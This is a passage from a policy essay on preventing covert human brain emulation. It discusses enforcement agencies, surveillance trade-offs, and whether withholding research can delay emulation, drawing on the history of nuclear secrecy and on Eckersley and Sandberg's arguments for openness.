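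Making unlicensed work a crime would deter some of it before any investigation began. Scher guesses that a ban would cut advanced AI research effort to between 1 and 10% of its previous level, because most people and investors obey the law. If the same fraction of the roughly 500 people who work directly on emulation carried on, 5 to 50 would remain, possibly enough for the core of one covert lab.

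The agency would then need power to search buildings and computers. For international cases, Scher suggests that a judge appointed with the host country's consent could approve warrants. This would keep the final decision away from both local officials protecting a lab and foreign officials abusing the process. A warrant should also specify what happens to the emulation. Officers who cut the power might destroy its recent memories, or leave the only copy with the people accused of abusing it.

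The agency would need the power to demand records from utilities, suppliers, banks and cloud companies, though the American rulings on meter data suggest it might have to ask about one suspected site at a time. It would also need agreements with agencies abroad to share evidence and hand over suspects. Otherwise a lab could scan a brain in one country and run the emulation in another, leaving each country with only part of the evidence.

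Existing research oversight offers a model for lawful labs, but it doesn't extend to emulation. American ethics boards review research on human subjects before it begins, but the rules define a human subject as a living individual, which excludes a dead donor's brain and probably an emulation too. Animal-research boards would review the recordings that a lab made from living mice, but not what it did to the emulated mouse afterwards. In The Hastings Center's *Should Pandora's Brain Be Regulated?*, the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno pointed out that regulators closely scrutinize scientists who put human neurons into a monkey embryo, but ignore engineers who might create a humanlike mind in a machine. He suggested that industry adopt advance reviews like those for drug trials.

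Reviews depend on labs coming forward, so they can't find covert labs. But they can make it harder to use a lawful lab as cover. Scher suggests placing full-time auditors in high-risk AI organisations, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at nuclear power plants since 1978. An auditor in each licensed emulation lab could also watch for theft.

As of 2026, laws on large-scale computing mostly cover AI training. In the European Union, a company that uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a general-purpose AI model must notify the European Commission. A California law in force since January 2026 sets safety and reporting duties for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and protects employees who report serious dangers. A US executive order had required developers to tell the federal government about models above the same threshold, but President Trump revoked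 it in January 2025. Running one emulation for about six months would take more than 10²⁵ operations, but the European rule counts only those used for training. Under these laws, a company could probably run a human emulation without telling anybody, unless fitting the emulation to brain recordings counted as training an AI model.

### Cost, surveillance and states that cheat

The cost of these measures would be hard to justify before a human emulation was close. The interviews would be cheap, at 45 staff, but changing every advanced chip and following up hundreds of false alarms would be expensive. An agency could limit the expense by starting with a tip line, a few specialists and the reports that customs officers and banks already collect, then adding the rest if somebody emulated a mouse. The weakness of that plan is that replacing chips takes time, and the chips needed for a human emulation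 might already be in warehouses by then.

Surveillance is a more serious objection. Scher warns that governments could use measures like his for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Kembery warns that rules based on scarce information can themselves do harm. An agency that could read any company's programs and enter any laboratory would attract officials who wanted those powers for other purposes. Researchers mapping brains to study dementia would be the most likely to trigger its alarms.

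Some measures are much more invasive than others. Scher considers whistleblower programmes minimally invasive and expects them to be among the most effective. An agency could rely mainly on tips and on records of a few unusual goods, and ask a court for anything more only when two independent clues pointed to the same place. It would then be less likely to find a lab that made its own lenses and whose staff kept quiet. That seems a reasonable trade-off for now, given how little anyone knows about whether emulations would suffer.

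No agency design can solve the problem of a government that breaks its own rules. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a weapons programme, which other countries thought it had eliminated by 2016. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute, investigations later proved that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014, and the convention's members tried for a decade to make it comply, without success. In July 2025 the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons said he had no doubt that the former authorities had continuously tried to mislead his inspectors about the size of the programme. Those attempts had failed, but the inspectors had still been unable to finish their work.

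That changed when a new government came to power and promised to cooperate. In July 2026, AP reported that the organisation had approved plans to destroy part of a recently declared stockpile, including ingredients for a nerve agent. The treaty had at least given other states a standard to hold Syria to and inspectors ready to go in when the politics allowed. Inspectors who waited as long for an emulation lab might find nothing, because officials about to lose power could delete their emulations in an afternoon, while a chemical stockpile takes months to destroy safely.

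## Can withholding research stop others from building emulations?

If a protection agency can't count on finding covert labs, scientists could try to stop anyone from learning how to build an emulation. They could keep an important result to themselves, or a government could classify it. Nobody has tried this with brain emulation, but nuclear physicists tried it in 1939 and 1940, with some success.

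Withholding research makes the most sense if nearly all of the work is easy to repeat but a few results are very hard to get. Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Carl Shulman, lists three inputs to emulation: computers, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, which turns the images into a working model. She thinks the neuroscience is the most likely bottleneck. If a team worked out the rules neurons follow and didn't publish them, everyone else would have to find them independently.

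The delay from withholding a result depends on how many other groups are looking for it. If n other groups each have a chance r of finding it in any year, the average wait until one succeeds is roughly 1/(n × r) years. At a 5% chance each, that is two years with ten groups and twenty years with one.

### What is already public

Much of what an emulation lab would need is in the open literature.

| Input | Already public | Still missing |
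|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Complete fly maps, a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | A whole mouse or human map |
| Imaging | Methods for swelling, staining and photographing tissue | Fast microscopes that also resolve every synapse |
| Simulation | Free programs such as NEST and NEURON | Software proven on a detailed model of a whole human brain |
| Functional model | Equations for how neurons fire | Rules for learning over hours and days |

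Research that has already been published cannot be withheld, and it includes a plan for filling the remaining gaps in knowledge. Zanichelli and colleagues propose emulating small animals, learning from them how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, and using that to infer how neurons behave in larger brains.

The functional model is the biggest gap. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online discussion of a plan to emulate a human before 2040, covers what building one would require. Thought is too fast for chemicals to travel far, so most signalling must be electrical, and it depends on proteins in the neurons' membranes. Dozens of kinds may matter, far more than current stains can show at once. One participant sees about a 70% chance that this will block the plan, and a 30% chance that glia, the brain's other main class of cells, will. Another worries more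 that researchers lack a good routine for comparing a simulation with living tissue and working out why they differ. They could practise on organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a dish, by recording their activity, scanning them and checking whether the scan predicts the recordings.

Medical researchers would do much of this research anyway. Many epilepsy drugs act on membrane proteins, and people who study dementia want to know how synapses store memories. A scientist could publish a learning rule without thinking about emulation. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* acknowledges a case for holding off on such research until the risks are clearer. But the same fields also serve medicine, pollution monitoring and landmine detection, and the article tentatively concludes that the near-term benefits probably outweigh the risks.

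Schons complains that the work is scattered across separate academic labs. That slows the field down, but it also means no single director could decide to keep a result quiet.

### The physicists who tried it

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. The historian Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work and suspected that he wanted money.

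Withholding a result does little to delay others once the findings that lead to it have been published. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that only Leo Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the six years before chemists in Germany discovered that uranium atoms can split. The chemists published at once, and Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of a chain reaction within about a week of the news in January 1939.

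Szilard tried to keep secret how many neutrons each fission releases, a number that would show whether a chain reaction in uranium was possible. Under the plan, physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had found what first, but editors would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would get the manuscripts. Fermi's first response was "Nuts!", though he agreed to abide by his colleagues' majority view. A group in Washington and two prominent British physicists also promised to help.

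Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused to join a pact to withhold fission research. A news report had wrongly implied that Americans had already published the important result. The team also doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and feared that losing credit would cost them funding for nuclear power. In April 1939 they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

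A pact to withhold research fails if one member publishes. If twenty labs can each publish a result, and each independently has a 95% chance of withholding it, the chance that all twenty withhold it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

The physicists did better in 1940, with Europe at war. Szilard held back his paper on reactors. George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia University, asked Fermi to keep quiet about his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for reactors. Louis Turner at Princeton delayed a paper that, without his realising it, described the easiest route to a bomb, which used the element later named plutonium. That summer Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a committee to read American papers on fission before publication and hold back the sensitive ones. Physicists ran the committee without government involvement. According to a book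 review in Inference, the team that discovered plutonium that December sent two letters to the journal *Physical Review*, but the details did not appear until after the war.

Weart thinks the carbon result could conceivably have changed the course of the war. German scientists measured carbon wrongly later in 1940, gave up on it, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Katja Grace studied Szilard's secrecy efforts in work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much because the Germans were far behind for unrelated reasons. MIRI also says the secrecy effort largely ended with Joliot-Curie's refusal, which is hard to reconcile with Weart's findings about 1940.

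Some important nuclear papers were published despite efforts to withhold them, and did little harm. In June 1940, two physicists at Berkeley published their discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium. Ord reports that Soviet scientists noticed the paper only three years later, after spies had told them about plutonium.

### How Georgy Flerov noticed the silence

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant, looked through recent foreign journals and found that they no longer carried articles on nuclear physics. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet research.

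Flerov had a personal reason to look, because he and a colleague had discovered in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet project, as saying that the lack of any American response to this discovery helped convince the Soviets that work on a bomb was under way.

The story probably overstates Flerov's influence. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* notes that nobody knows whether Stalin saw the letter. Ord dates the Soviet discovery of the missing names to 1940, and Soviet spies were reporting on the British and American work by 1941. An archivist's introduction to a letter from Kurchatov, who led the Soviet project, attributes Stalin's first small programme to pressure from scientists and to intelligence reports.

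The censorship was hardly secret. TIME reported that two American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship", and that *Physical Review* had so little left to print that it was coming out monthly instead of twice a month.

Emulation researchers would find it at least as hard to stop publishing unnoticed, because the field is so small that a foreign intelligence service could check whether each of them was still publishing.

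### Eckersley and Sandberg's case for openness

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) ask in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* which course of research is least likely to end in catastrophe. Their answer depends on when emulation arrives, which of its inputs is ready last, and whether anyone can keep computers secure.

They think emulation would be broadly safer if it came sooner, because computers would be slower and its effects more gradual. By the earlier chip estimates, a million of today's chips could run only 50 emulations at normal speed, while a million chips from the late 2040s might run roughly 1,400 to 28,000.

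They suggest, with less confidence, that it may also be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. Presumably many people would already have been scanned by the time the functional model was ready, so no single person's copies would dominate. If the functional model came first, whoever finished the first scan might have the only emulation for some time.

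Keeping the functional model secret would give more people time to scan brains. But it would also delay emulation until computers are faster, which Eckersley and Sandberg consider more dangerous.

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* concludes that the safety of openness depends on computer security. If owners can protect their machines, publishing the technology makes it safer, probably because many groups could then build emulations and examine each other's work, so no secretive group would have a monopoly. If attackers can usually break in, openness may be more dangerous, presumably because the published methods would show them how to run emulations on stolen computers. One of the paper's scenarios is called "The Attacker Always Wins", according to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a thread on a science-fiction forum.

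Eckersley and Sandberg point to arguments that computers can be made secure, and so tentatively favour open scientific methods and open-source software. A year later, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), Eckersley said that engineers could build computers that were encrypted at every level, but that nobody did because they were inconvenient to work with. This has improved somewhat, since some newer chips, including the H100, can protect a customer's data while processing it.

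The weak point in the case for publishing is that publication is permanent. A government that withholds a method can release it later, once computers are secure, but it cannot take back a published method if computers turn out to be still easy to break into.

### Would partial progress help AI developers?

A different objection, made in a forum post, is that emulation research will speed up AI long before it produces an emulation. The post's author expects superhuman AI to wipe out humanity, and thinks a complete human emulation might help prevent this because it could think quickly and would share human values. But researchers will first produce partial emulations, such as accurate models of single neurons or pieces of cortex, which AI developers could use. On this view, the research does good only if it is finished, and solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem is harmful.

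The objection is stronger because researchers would probably use machine learning to fill gaps in their data. Training a program to be useful is easier than making it work the way a person does, so the resulting system could become more capable without becoming more human.

The author doesn't think secrecy would help. A closed group would be too small to solve such a hard problem, and an open one would leak everything useful to AI companies. A group also couldn't stay safe by copying a brain without trying to understand it, because tools that can copy a whole brain can also copy a useful part. The author concludes that people should not do the research at all, rather than do it and not publish it.

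It isn't clear how much AI developers would gain. Salamon agrees that all three inputs to emulation also speed up brain-like AI. However, the post's author concedes that neuroscience seems to have contributed little to AI so far, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work. That doesn't fully answer the objection, since even an uncompetitive emulation could contain a learning rule that AI companies wanted.

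One researcher replied in the comments that projects aimed at a human emulation are probably harmful, but that some connectome research is well worth doing. Tens of thousands of papers already describe the mouse cortex, where most of the learning happens, so a complete wiring map would add little that AI developers could use. The map would also be a snapshot, so it would show more about what an animal has learned than about how it learns.

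The researcher wants connectomes mainly for the parts of the brain that produce innate drives, such as the need for company. These parts contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and scientists carefully characterise about ten a year. Characterising them all would take centuries at that rate. A connectome could show which groups to study first. Knowing how the brain produces kindness might help engineers build kind AI. The post's author remained sceptical but was unsure about projects that only map wiring.

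A published human connectome is a bigger risk than this exchange suggests, because it would let a covert lab skip the scan. A government could reasonably let scientists publish animal connectomes and scanning methods but restrict access to complete human scans. It could also justify the restriction as protecting the donors' privacy.

### How much time could withholding buy?

The history of nuclear weapons suggests that withheld research stays secret for months or a few years. Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British programmes between about two months and two years after each breakthrough. Those programmes had wartime security, which university neuroscience departments lack.

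That emulation works at all might be both the most valuable secret and the hardest to keep. Ord counts the feasibility of the atomic bomb among the most important secrets of the war, because governments hesitated to spend heavily on something that might prove impossible. The Soviet Union expanded its bomb programme immediately after Hiroshima. A mouse emulation that learned and behaved like a real mouse could similarly lead governments to spend more on emulation, even if its makers never revealed how they built it.

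Trying to withdraw published information can draw attention to it. In August 1945 the American government released the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb project. The first version contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, a build-up of by-products that can shut a reactor down. Officials cut that sentence from the second version. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and realised from the omission that the problem was important.

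Szilard himself stopped relying on secrecy. CERN Courier recounts that he and other scientists in Chicago, thinking about the post-war world, warned that nobody could keep the ideas behind the bomb secret. They wanted international control of bomb-making material. The nearest equivalents to that material for emulation are scanning microscopes, well-preserved brains and large groups of chips.

A general policy of withholding research would make a covert lab harder to find. Suppose 25 of the field's 500 specialists join one and stop publishing, and a tenth of the others publish nothing that year for ordinary reasons. An agency looking into everyone who published nothing would have about 70 people to check, compared with 500 if nobody were allowed to publish. Under such a policy, the agency would also know less about what to look for. If scientists classified a new scanning method, customs officers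 and lens makers would not recognise an order for the parts.
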